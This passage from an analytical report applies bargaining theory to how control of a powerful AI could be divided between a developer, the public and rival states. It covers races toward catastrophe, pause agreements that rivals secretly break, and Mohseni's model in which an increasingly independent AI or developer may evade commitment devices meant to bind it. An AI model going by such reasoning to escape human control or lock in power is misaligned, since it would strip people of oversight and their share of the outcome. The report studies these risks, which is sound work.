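x = d_D + [r_P/(r_D + r_P)] × (1 − d_D − d_P),

where d_D and d_P are the fallbacks and r_D and r_P the impatience rates of the developer and the public. The fraction in square brackets is the developer's share of the surplus. Here it is 0.5/(1.5 + 0.5), or 25%, so the developer gets 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.92 of the total instead of 0.94.

The same hurry would cost a weaker developer much more. The table keeps the public's fallback at 0.02.

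| Developer's impatience compared with the public's | Developer's share of the surplus | Share of the total with a fallback of 0.90 | Share of the total with a fallback of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| 3 times | 25% | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| 10 times | 9% | 0.907 | 0.362 |

Impatience matters little to a developer that already controls nearly everything, because it still earns 0.90 while it waits and a delay postpones only its share of the surplus. The developer with 0.30 has a surplus of 0.68 to bargain over, so it has far more to lose from impatience.

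Negotiators can prepare for a long dispute. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, notes that Margaret Thatcher's government had the Coal Board stockpile a year's worth of coal before taking on the miners' union. A developer could similarly invest in a longer lead. Counting only the effect on the developer's terms with the public, removing the 1% monthly risk is worth 0.02 of the total to the strong developer and 0.17 to the weak one.

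All this assumes that the race makes only the developer more impatient. That could be true if the public would get the same terms whoever led, for example because the rival would sign the same agreement and be bound by it. But the rival might ignore the developer's promises. The public's gains from a deal would then end when the developer's did, and the public's impatience rate would also rise to 1.5%. The two sides would split the surplus equally again, and the developer would get 0.94 of the total, the same as without a race.

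Muthoo describes a similar danger, in which two firms are negotiating over the returns from a new technology when an outsider makes it obsolete by inventing a better one. Binmore and colleagues handle such interruptions by adding the rate at which they occur to each side's impatience rate. This leaves the split unchanged if the two sides are equally impatient, and otherwise moves it closer to equal. If the developer's rate is 0.5% a month and the public's is 1.5%, the developer gets 75% of the surplus and 0.96 of the total. Adding a shared interruption risk of 1% a month raises the rates to 1.5% and 2.5%, which reduces the developer's share to 62.5% of the surplus and 0.95 of the total.

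If the developer can leave the bargaining, deploy alone and permanently secure 0.90, hurry has no effect on the terms, because the developer would still leave rather than accept less.

### The fallback may not last

Under the Nash solution, when the developer's fallback payoff falls, its share of the total falls by half that amount. If both sides expect the fall, the developer can get worse terms even before it happens.

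Coles (1994), in *Dynamic Bargaining Theory*, studies bargaining when the parties' opportunities change over time, and calls the solution based only on current conditions "myopic". Coles and Muthoo (2003), in *Bargaining in a non-stationary environment*, show that alternating offers then lead to a single outcome if conditions change smoothly and the time between offers is very short. They extend this result to running incomes that change during the talks.

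If the parties are equally impatient and utility is transferable, the developer gets a weighted average of its present and future Nash shares, with weights that decline at the impatience rate. If the parties don't sign today, they get their current running incomes for a short time and then whatever they would agree on next. Signing today gains them the surplus for that short time, which they split equally. Repeating this step for every later date gives the weighted average.

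Suppose everyone knows that the developer's running income will fall from 0.90 to 0.60 in a year, when a rival catches up. The developer's Nash share is 0.94 before the fall and 0.79 after it. With an impatience rate of 6% a year, the first year has only about 6% of the weight, so the developer gets about 0.80 of the total today. Its current lead adds almost nothing to its share, because a permanent agreement mostly covers the time after the lead is gone.

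The risk of a rival overtaking the developer can have the same effect. In the calculation that gave the developer 0.92, an agreement offered no protection from the rival. Suppose instead that it does, perhaps because the public includes a government that can deny the rival chips. Without an agreement, the developer earns 0.90 only until the rival overtakes it. With an impatience rate of 0.5% and a risk of 1% a month, that income is worth as much as a permanent income of

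0.90 × 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 0.30.

So a developer that seems to have a fallback payoff of 0.90 may really have one of 0.30. Its share of the total then depends on what the public could expect from the rival.

| | The rival would leave the public with 0.02 | The rival would give the public the same terms |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement doesn't protect the developer | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| An agreement protects the developer | 0.64 | 0.47 |

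Hurry alone lowers the developer's payoff by 0.02, and the weaker fallback alone lowers it by 0.30. Together they lower it by 0.47, because the weaker fallback creates a large surplus and the hurry then reduces the developer's share of it. The public's greatest bargaining advantage in a race may therefore be its ability to keep the rival away. The public gets even more if it wouldn't mind dealing with the rival instead.

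A developer that could secure 0.90 of the total by deploying irreversibly would refuse both 0.64 and 0.47. If the developer is about to lose that option, the public has to offer at least 0.90 before then, or the developer will stop negotiating and deploy. A developer whose lead is shrinking therefore has a reason to deploy early, even if it would have preferred to keep negotiating.

### When waiting pays

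A developer that is pulling ahead may want to delay an agreement. Suppose its running income is 0.50 now and will be 0.90 in a year. If the public looked only at the present, it would offer the developer 0.74 of the total. By waiting a year, the developer would earn 0.50 in the meantime and then get 0.94. Together these are worth about 0.914 today, so it should reject the offer of 0.74.

A public that looked ahead would offer the developer about 0.928 immediately. Both sides prefer this to waiting. The public would get 0.072, whereas waiting would give it the equivalent of about 0.058. In this model, a developer that is pulling ahead gains by waiting only if the public's offers don't reflect the developer's future lead.

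If they don't, even slow progress makes waiting worthwhile. During a short delay, the developer goes without its half of the surplus, but any rise in its fallback raises its later share by half as much. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the fallback rises each year by more than the yearly impatience rate multiplied by the surplus. At a rate of 6%, this threshold is only about 0.005 a year for a surplus of 0.08 and about 0.029 for a surplus of 0.48.

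The public may have good reasons not to look ahead, though. Any developer would like the public to believe its lead is growing, and forecasts of AI progress are hard to check. If the developer can't prove its claim, it may have to wait for the lead to appear, even though both sides would have done better to sign earlier.

### A catastrophe that hurts both sides

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of how a race could make AI more dangerous. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. That team's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

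The teams also feel some "enmity" towards each other. If it is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The leader needs to take only enough risk to make overtaking unattractive. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70% if enmity is 1 and 40% if it is 0.5.

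More teams usually make a disaster more likely in this model and, surprisingly, so does more information. For two teams with an enmity of 1 whose capabilities can differ by as much as their safety levels, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, and 67% if both teams know both capabilities.

To put such a risk into the bargain, suppose that deploying alone in a hurry has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each side 1, as much as the whole value of controlling the AI. The 15% comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, who chose it after looking at surveys of AI researchers. Assume for now that an agreement would avoid the risk completely. The fallbacks become

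developer: 0.85 × 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.615

public: 0.85 × 0.02 − 0.15 = −0.133.

The surplus is now 0.518. The Nash solution gives the developer half of it, 0.259, and therefore 0.874 of the total.

The cost of the catastrophe has no effect on this result. It lowers each side's fallback by 0.15, which adds 0.30 to the surplus, and each side gets its 0.15 back when they split it. If the catastrophe cost each side 5 instead of 1, the developer would still get 0.874. The developer gets less than 0.94 only because a 15% chance of losing its lead over the public reduces the expected lead from 0.88 to 0.748.

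Under the same assumptions as before, if deploying alone is an outside option, the public only has to match what the developer could get by leaving. The developer therefore gets 0.615 of the total and none of the surplus. The risk of catastrophe makes leaving less attractive to the developer, and the public doesn't have to compensate it for that. The public's fear of a catastrophe doesn't weaken its position either, because it can keep the developer from leaving by offering 0.615.

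The size of the catastrophe therefore matters in this version. Each extra unit of loss to the developer lowers its share by 0.15, until the loss reaches about 1.8. Beyond that, leaving is worth less to the developer than the half it could get by continuing to talk, so it gets 0.50.

The shared loss from a catastrophe cancels out under the Nash rule only if it is the same for both sides. If the public would lose 2 and the developer 1, the Nash solution would give the developer about 0.949 of the total, more than it would get with no risk of catastrophe. The side that would lose more accepts a smaller share to avoid the catastrophe, so if the losses were reversed, the developer would get about 0.799.

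If the developer and the public would lose equally from a catastrophe, the developer gets 0.874 by threatening a hurried deployment and 0.94 by threatening a careful one. The hurried deployment is the better threat only if the public's loss would exceed the developer's by at least 0.88. That might be true of a company that ordinary safety concerns hardly affect, but not of one that expects to share everyone's fate.

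### A deal with one developer may not remove the danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human experts in every field. Each company gains by arriving earlier but bears only part of the extra danger its speed creates. In this scenario, the race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximized the companies' joint payoff, it would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. These results are not forecasts, and Gan treats 75% as the upper end of a range.

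If just one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partway, so much of the danger remains. Safety audits alone don't solve this problem either. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan expects them to keep racing as fast as before, since each company still gains as much by speeding up.

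An agreement between the public and one developer could have the same weakness. The table shows the developer's share of control if there is no catastrophe, at different levels of remaining risk after a deal. Deploying alone still has a 15% risk of catastrophe, and each side still loses 1 if there is one.

| Risk of catastrophe with an agreement | Developer's share under the Nash rule | Developer's share if deploying alone is an outside option |
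|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.874 | 0.615 |
| 5% | 0.894 | 0.700 |
| 10% | 0.916 | 0.794 |
| 15% | 0.940 | 0.900 |

In the last row, an agreement does not change the risk of catastrophe, so the developer gets the same share as if there were no risk. The public benefits from the developer's fear only to the extent that an agreement makes the developer safer.

Delay may also reduce the danger. In Gan's model, safety research continues while companies slow down, so they reach each level of capability knowing more about how to control it. The parties can get this benefit without prolonging their talks by signing early and including slower deployment in the agreement.

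### Would the developer really deploy?

If the catastrophe reduced each side's payoff by more than 5.1, a developer with no rival would do worse by deploying alone than by leaving the AI switched off, because 0.85 × 0.90 is less than 15% of that loss. Both sides' fallbacks would then be zero, and the Nash solution would give the developer 0.50 of the total instead of 0.874. The shared loss therefore cancels out only while the threat to deploy is believable, and a rival can make it believable again.

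*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two states deciding whether to deploy a very powerful AI first. The first to deploy gets nearly the whole prize if the AI is safe, but both states suffer equally if it isn't. Suppose the prize is worth 1, deployment costs 0.10, and there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that each state values at −6. The leader's expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.90 − 0.10 = −0.15. The follower's is −0.90, because it faces the same risk with no chance of the prize. Each state would therefore rather lead than follow, even though leading has a negative expected payoff.

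If the catastrophe caused a loss of 20 instead of 6, both payoffs would be much lower, but leading would still be better by 0.75. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which states deploy at an expected loss. A worse catastrophe makes this region larger, because more deployments have an expected loss and the states still don't wait.

If a state thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, the cost of a catastrophe matters again, but a higher cost gives the state more reason to race. Suppose it estimates a 15% risk of catastrophe if it leads and 25% if its rival does. Leading then reduces the risk by 10 percentage points, which, with a cost of 6, adds 0.60 to the state's gain from going first. If both states think their own AI is safer, the one more worried about a catastrophe may race harder.

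A developer bargaining with the public could reason like Tan's states. If the rival would deploy as soon as the talks failed, with the same risk, holding back wouldn't protect the developer. The developer would then deploy no matter how bad a catastrophe would be, so its threat to deploy would be believable, though without the race it would be suicidal. If an agreement would also stop the rival, the Nash solution would again give the developer 0.874 of the total.

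Tan assumes that the rival will deploy if a state waits, but Roussel and colleagues let both states pause. A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses takes no such risk and can still win. The cost of a catastrophe now matters a great deal, because the states can avoid it by both pausing. For two equally capable states, Roussel and colleagues' formulas give the following thresholds, where a safe victory is worth 1.

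| Situation | A state pauses if the other also pauses, when the cost exceeds | A state pauses even if the other races, when the cost exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| A safe loser still gets 0.30 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The winner takes everything, with more technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if the cost is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same. More uncertainty makes pausing more attractive because cutting corners is less likely to decide who wins.

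When the states aren't equal, the leader may pause while the other races. If the leader would have an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, this happens at costs between about 1.4 and 3.6. The state behind gambles because it has little to lose, while the leader is far enough ahead to be careful.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because experts, the public and governments increasingly see losing control of AI as a serious danger. Their evidence, which includes opinion polls, open letters and international summits, shows growing concern, but not that any government puts the harm from losing control above the thresholds in the table.

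The outcome also depends on what rivals can observe. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can each stop developing permanently. If each immediately sees the other stop, neither goes past a certain limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. Both may keep going until a disaster occurs if they learn too slowly that the other has stopped, or if they think their rival is probably the kind that never stops.

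In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. The paper mainly studies equilibria in which firms respond to current capabilities rather than past behaviour. When the risk is low, the only such equilibrium is racing. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but restraint is. This conflicts with Tan's conclusion about whether danger deters a race, and the difference depends largely on whether one firm's restraint can change what its rival does.

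None of these race models includes a public that bargains with a developer, so none derives a bargained share. The figures 0.874 and 0.615 come from adding a similar risk to the bargaining formulas. The models also leave out much of what a deal might change. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states choose once between racing and pausing, and the race ends when one succeeds. Tan assumes that both states suffer equally from a catastrophe and, in the basic model, that their AIs are equally safe. Gan holds safety effort fixed and has each company choose one research share for the whole race.

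A model that combined racing and bargaining would have to let the deal affect the race. If every developer expected to give the public half of the total, winning would be worth less, and they might take fewer risks. Tan finds that two rivals who will share the prize equally have no reason to deploy first. But a large share for the public wouldn't remove the reason to deploy first if the winner still kept the rest, because half of an enormous prize may be enough to race for.

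## Agreeing early and keeping the agreement

The discussion so far covers cases where one side knows it can deploy alone. Before that is known, any party that might get there first could also lose the race, so an agreement can work like insurance.

Suppose two states each have an even chance of becoming the developer in the running example. The winner would get 0.90 by deploying alone and the loser 0.02, so each state's expected fallback is 0.46. If both value control in proportion to how much they have, the Nash solution gives each state 0.50, which is its fallback plus half of the 0.08 surplus. They could also wait until they know who won and then agree on 0.94 for the winner and 0.06 for the loser, which also averages 0.50. Signing early therefore makes them better off only if they dislike risk or if a later deal might fail.

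### An even gamble worth 100 units

Forethought's example of the United States and China shows how large the gain can be. The winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. Both countries have logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them. One unit has a utility of 0, 10 units a utility of 1, and 10,000 units a utility of 4. At even odds, each country's expected utility is 2, so the gamble is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units.

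If the United States wins with probability p, its fallback utility is 4p and China's is 4(1 − p). An equal split gives each side 5,000 units, for a utility of about 3.70. The United States accepts this split if 4p is below 3.70, and China accepts it if 4(1 − p) is below 3.70, so both accept when p is between roughly 0.08 and 0.92.

They won't necessarily agree on an equal split, though. If the United States gets x units, the Nash solution maximizes

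(log₁₀ x − 4p)(log₁₀(10,000 − x) − 4(1 − p)).

In the table, the surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side gets just enough to match its gamble.

| Chance that the United States wins | Value of the gamble to the United States and China, in units | Surplus, in units | US share of the total | US share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 and 100 | 9,800 | 50% | 50% |
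| 0.90 | 3,981 and 2.5 | 6,016 | 88% | 81% |
| 0.99 | 9,120 and 1.1 | 879 | 98% | 83% |

The surplus from a deal shrinks toward zero as the winner becomes clear. If the United States had a 0.99 probability of winning, China would still gain enormously from a deal, but the United States would get only about 8% more than it could expect without one.

With linear utility, where each unit is worth as much as the last, the gain disappears whatever the odds, because the gamble is worth its average payoff. The United States would accept no less than about 50%, 90% and 99% of the total in the three cases. A government that mainly wants its people to live well might be close to the logarithmic case, while one that wants to spread its ideology as widely as possible might be close to the linear one.

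The result also depends on how much the loser keeps. If it kept 100 units instead of 1, an even gamble would be worth 1,000 units. With the running example's payoffs of 0.90 and 0.02 and logarithmic utility, the gamble is worth about 0.13 of the total. Even if both states expect to reach an efficient deal once the winner is known, with about 0.95 going to the winner and 0.05 to the loser, the gamble is worth only about 0.22 to each of them now, less than half of the 0.5 each would get from an equal split today.

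Forethought proves that the expected surplus can't grow while the parties wait, provided they agree on the odds and revise them rationally. The leader may still want to hold out. Suppose the United States has a 90% chance of winning, and news next month will move this to either 81% or 99%, with equal probability. If the two sides always split the surplus equally in units, agreeing today would give the United States about 6,990 units and China 3,010, while waiting is worth about 7,490 units to the United States and only 1,350 to China. China could therefore offer the United States 7,600 units now and keep 2,400, which both would prefer to waiting.

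This kind of insurance helps only parties that might win. A public that could never build such an AI has no chance of winning to offer in exchange, so two states could insure each other and leave everyone else out.

### When the parties disagree about the odds

Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Fearon uses the case to show how private information can cause a war. Japan knew more than Russia did about the Japanese army and about Russia's weaknesses, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about either.

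If the United States and China each put their own chance of winning at 90%, then with linear utility no split is acceptable to both. Risk aversion makes a deal more robust. Each side then needs 3,981 units to accept, which leaves about 2,040 to divide, and an equal split fails only if one side puts its own chance above about 92%.

A jointly owned AI could even let the parties benefit from their disagreement. In Critch and Russell's cake example, Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, and each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. If their robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from splitting it equally.

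Critch and Russell prove that every efficient policy contains bets like this one. At each step, the AI maximizes

w₁P₁U₁ + w₂P₂U₂.

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights the parties agreed on at the start, and U₁ and U₂ are their expected utilities, each calculated from that party's own beliefs. P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that each party's original beliefs gave to everything the AI has observed since, given what the AI did. The AI therefore shifts priority towards the party that predicted better. If both have the same beliefs, the priorities never change. An AI with fixed weights can't carry out the cake bet, because its objective doesn't depend on the colour.

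The effect on the agreed shares can be large. With logarithmic utility, each party's share of the total equals its current priority. Suppose the developer's priority starts at 0.94 and the public's at 0.06, and then events occur that one side had given an 80% chance and the other 20%.

| What happens | Developer's share of the total | Public's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.94 | 0.06 |
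| One event that the developer predicted better | 0.984 | 0.016 |
| One event that the public predicted better | 0.797 | 0.203 |
| Two events that the public predicted better | 0.495 | 0.505 |

Before the first event, the developer expects an average share of about 0.947 and the public expects about 0.166. Each side expects to gain because it trusts its own forecast. With linear utility, the bets are more extreme, and the side with the higher priority at the time gets all the control.

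A public that accepts such bets may simply lose out because it probably knows less about the AI than the developer does. The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch suggests that a party with less information might instead give up some control in exchange for the other side's knowledge. The parties could also lie about their beliefs or fallbacks, and the theorem doesn't ensure that anyone stays above its fallback.

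That last gap is serious here because, after a single event that the public predicted better, the developer is entitled to 0.797 but could still get 0.90 by deploying alone. Critch and Russell acknowledge that these contracts work only if the parties still uphold them after the bets are settled.

### Why would the winner keep its word?

The early agreement between the two states has the same weakness. The winner has promised to accept 0.50 but can take 0.90. Forethought points out that a state about to gain a decisive advantage has little to fear from sanctions or a bad reputation.

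Fearon described this commitment problem as one reason rational states fight even though both would prefer a settlement. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid shifts in power make the problem dangerous. The side that is temporarily strong can lock in a good outcome by using force now. To prevent this, the other side must promise at least as much in the future, but it will want to break that promise once it becomes stronger.

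Suppose a government can still shut a developer down this year. That would secure 0.50 of the total for the government permanently, leave the developer 0.30 and destroy the remaining 0.20. Both would prefer a permanent split of 0.60 and 0.40. From next year, however, the developer will be able to deploy alone and will leave the government only 0.06. If this year has 10% of the weight in the government's decision and later years have 90%, then even handing over everything this year gives the government only

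0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.06 = 0.154.

The government therefore shuts the developer down. If the government could still count on 0.45 in later years, a large enough payment this year would prevent the shutdown, because the total could reach 0.505.

Sharing more information wouldn't help, since neither side in this example is mistaken about anything. Powell makes a similar point about the 1930s, when Britain grew more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims. Powell also treats disputes over indivisible goods as commitment problems. States could agree to draw lots, for example, but this would work only if the loser accepted the result.

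*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence. Both the rising state and its rival would gladly agree that the rising state won't exploit its later dominance. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know that nothing would hold the rising state to that promise once it was dominant.

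### Halting an AI that both sides want

Mohseni applies this reasoning to the decision to let AI development continue. In the first of two periods, humans can halt development and keep what they have. If they don't, they bargain again in the second period with a more capable and independent AI. In the case this report considers, they would bargain with the developer that controls the AI. Humans halt development if they expect the second bargain to leave them worse off than halting would.

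Suppose halting development preserves the positions from before the AI, which an earlier example put at 0.60 of the total for the public and 0.05 for the developer. The public expects to end up with 0.06 if development continues, so it halts development. This wastes 0.35 of the total, although both parties would have preferred a split of 0.70 for the public and 0.30 for the developer.

Mohseni proves that if the stronger side can commit in advance to a later share, humans halt only when no share would make both sides better off. With halting as the fallback, the Nash solution would again give the developer 0.225 of the total. A developer that can't make a binding promise gets 0.05, so being bound is in its own interest.

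A developer that cares enough about the public doesn't need to bind itself. But in Mohseni's model, the required level of care is high, and it rises as the public becomes better off. One example is a fully independent developer with nearly all the bargaining power, a capability of 10, and resources five times as productive as before the AI. If halting would leave people as well off as they were before the AI, the developer must give the public's payoff a weight of about 0.84 to keep them from halting. The weight rises to about 0.90 if a generous first agreement already gives people what 30% of the resources would provide. A developer that treats people well now, but might not later, can therefore make them more inclined to halt.

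All of this assumes that the public can halt development and notices in time that it should. Mohseni recommends building commitment devices while people can still halt development, because the terms of any device built later will depend on the balance of power at that time. Even an early device has to bind a party that may eventually be smart enough to get around it.

### How long a pause can last

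In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long two rival countries would keep an agreement to pause AI development. One motivation for the calculation is a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040.

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because at first it makes most of its progress by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. The leader has those 12 months to detect the project and respond. But computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret project that starts later runs faster. The time to catch up shrinks to 8.61 months if the project starts after a year of pausing and to 5.74 months if it starts after two, even though the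 visible gap hasn't changed.

Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time and 1.0 if the rival detects it and resumes racing. Let q be the chance of detection in time. Cheating doesn't pay if

(1 − q) × 3.2 + q × 1.0 ≤ 2.5,

which requires q to be at least about 32%.

A shorter window requires more monitoring to reach that chance. If m is the average number of detections monitors would make a month, m must be at least 0.383 divided by the window's length in months. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and pausing instead of racing raises it by 1.5, so neither country will agree to an m above about 0.056. The window must therefore last at least 6.89 months, which it does until month 18.9. Until then, each country prefers to keep the agreement if it expects the other to do so.

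| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

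After month 31.8, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a secret project to catch up before the leader restarts, so the model no longer applies. Either way, the example falls well short of a five-year pause.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. The model covers one round of decisions at a time and assumes that every detection is accurate and public. It also assumes that the follower's own window for responding to a secret project by the leader stays at 12 months. If that window shrinks as computing power grows, cooperation may end at month 12.4.

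A more debatable assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes the paused frontier. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out the full pause would still reach the most advanced level of AI first. A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time, which a cautious government might find unacceptable.

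The threat to restart must also be believable. In the scenario behind Gan's model, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, and nothing deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less dangerous, and cooperation becomes sustainable only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

How the parties share control also affects how long the agreement lasts. Gan assumes that a pause preserves the shares of control that the countries would expect from a race. If the leader would get 60% in a race, the follower gains less from pausing, and cooperation ends at month 2.9. By Gan's formulas, an agreement that instead promised each country half would last until about month 17, because the follower would have more to lose by cheating and the leader would still gain enough to pay for the monitoring. A leader that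 negotiates for the largest share it can get may therefore end up with an agreement that soon collapses.

### Ways to bind the winner

If the developer is a company, courts can enforce some agreements, at least while the state is stronger than the company. Even then, Forethought notes, common-law courts may not enforce a promise to hand over income from a windfall that doesn't exist yet. States have no court above them, so Forethought considers other ways to make their agreements hold.

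The two states could expand in small, balanced steps, and each could retaliate if the other took too much. Suppose each gets 0.50 a year under the agreement and would get 0.46 if it collapsed. At an impatience rate of 6% a year, permanently losing 0.04 a year is equivalent to losing about 0.67 today, which is enough to deter a one-time grab worth 0.10. But a single move that permanently secured 0.90 a year would be worth about 6.7 more to a state than keeping the agreement. Balanced expansion therefore works only if no single move can be decisive and each side can see what the other is doing. Arms control treaties have tried to meet the first condition by limiting defences as well as weapons, so that both sides remained vulnerable. Forethought worries that a state could secretly amass the technology needed to break away.

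Shorter agreements require less trust but provide less insurance. Suppose the two states share control equally for ten years, and then the winner can renegotiate and get a share of 0.94. At the same impatience rate, the first ten years account for about 45% of the weight, so the winner's average share of the total is about 0.74. Both sides would also race to be ahead when the agreement expires. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, which Forethought thinks may have made the treaty possible. But no signatory expected to control the whole continent by then.

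AI might make stronger commitments possible. Each state could install systems that retaliate automatically, or that damage its own assets if it breaks the agreement. Its rival would have to verify that these systems work as described, which could be as hard as verifying the agreement. The states could also jointly build an AI-controlled force to enforce the terms. Historically, any enforcer strong enough to restrain great powers would have been the most valuable thing to capture. Forethought hopes that a jointly designed AI could be tamper-proof, but the whole agreement would then depend on that one system.

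Merging functions seems more promising because it weakens the temptation to break the agreement. Members of the European Union gradually combined their trade policies and, in many cases, their currencies, partly to make conflict harder to imagine. If two states develop their most advanced AI together and each controls something the other can't quickly replace, neither has a fallback of 0.90 any more. Neither state has to carry out a threat that would also hurt itself, but both have to stay dependent. A state that secretly builds its own replacement regains its old fallback.

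Forethought is unsure whether any of these devices would work but is more hopeful than not, partly because states could combine them. Political leaders might reject the most effective ones as too strange or untested. States also have little time to build them, because a state that already expects to win has much less reason to help.

### Signing before understanding the stakes

Early agreements also bind people before they know what they are giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A small group of insiders became extremely rich as a result. Claims on the resources of a future AI economy would be even harder to value, and people who could no longer earn much from their own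 work might never recover from a bad trade.

A party that regrets a deal because it turned out to be the winner didn't necessarily make a mistake by agreeing, just as buying insurance isn't a mistake because no accident happened. Forethought is concerned with a different kind of regret, in which people would come to see their original reasoning as flawed, whatever happened afterwards. It suggests testing whether the parties understand the deal, or letting a court or a trusted future AI cancel agreements that were unwise given what people knew at the time. Every winner could use the second safeguard to argue for escaping the deal, so someone has to be able to tell a real mistake from ordinary regret.

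Forethought also suggests limiting how much anyone can promise, perhaps to 10% of their future resources. This would still preserve much of the benefit. Suppose the United States and China are equally likely to win, and each promises the other a tenth of whatever it ends up with. The winner keeps about 9,000 units and the loser gets about 1,000. With logarithmic utility, each side values this deal as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 100 without a deal and 5,000 with an equal split. Even a promise of 1% would raise the value to about 1,000. A winner that owes a tenth of its resources also has less reason to break its promise than one that owes half.
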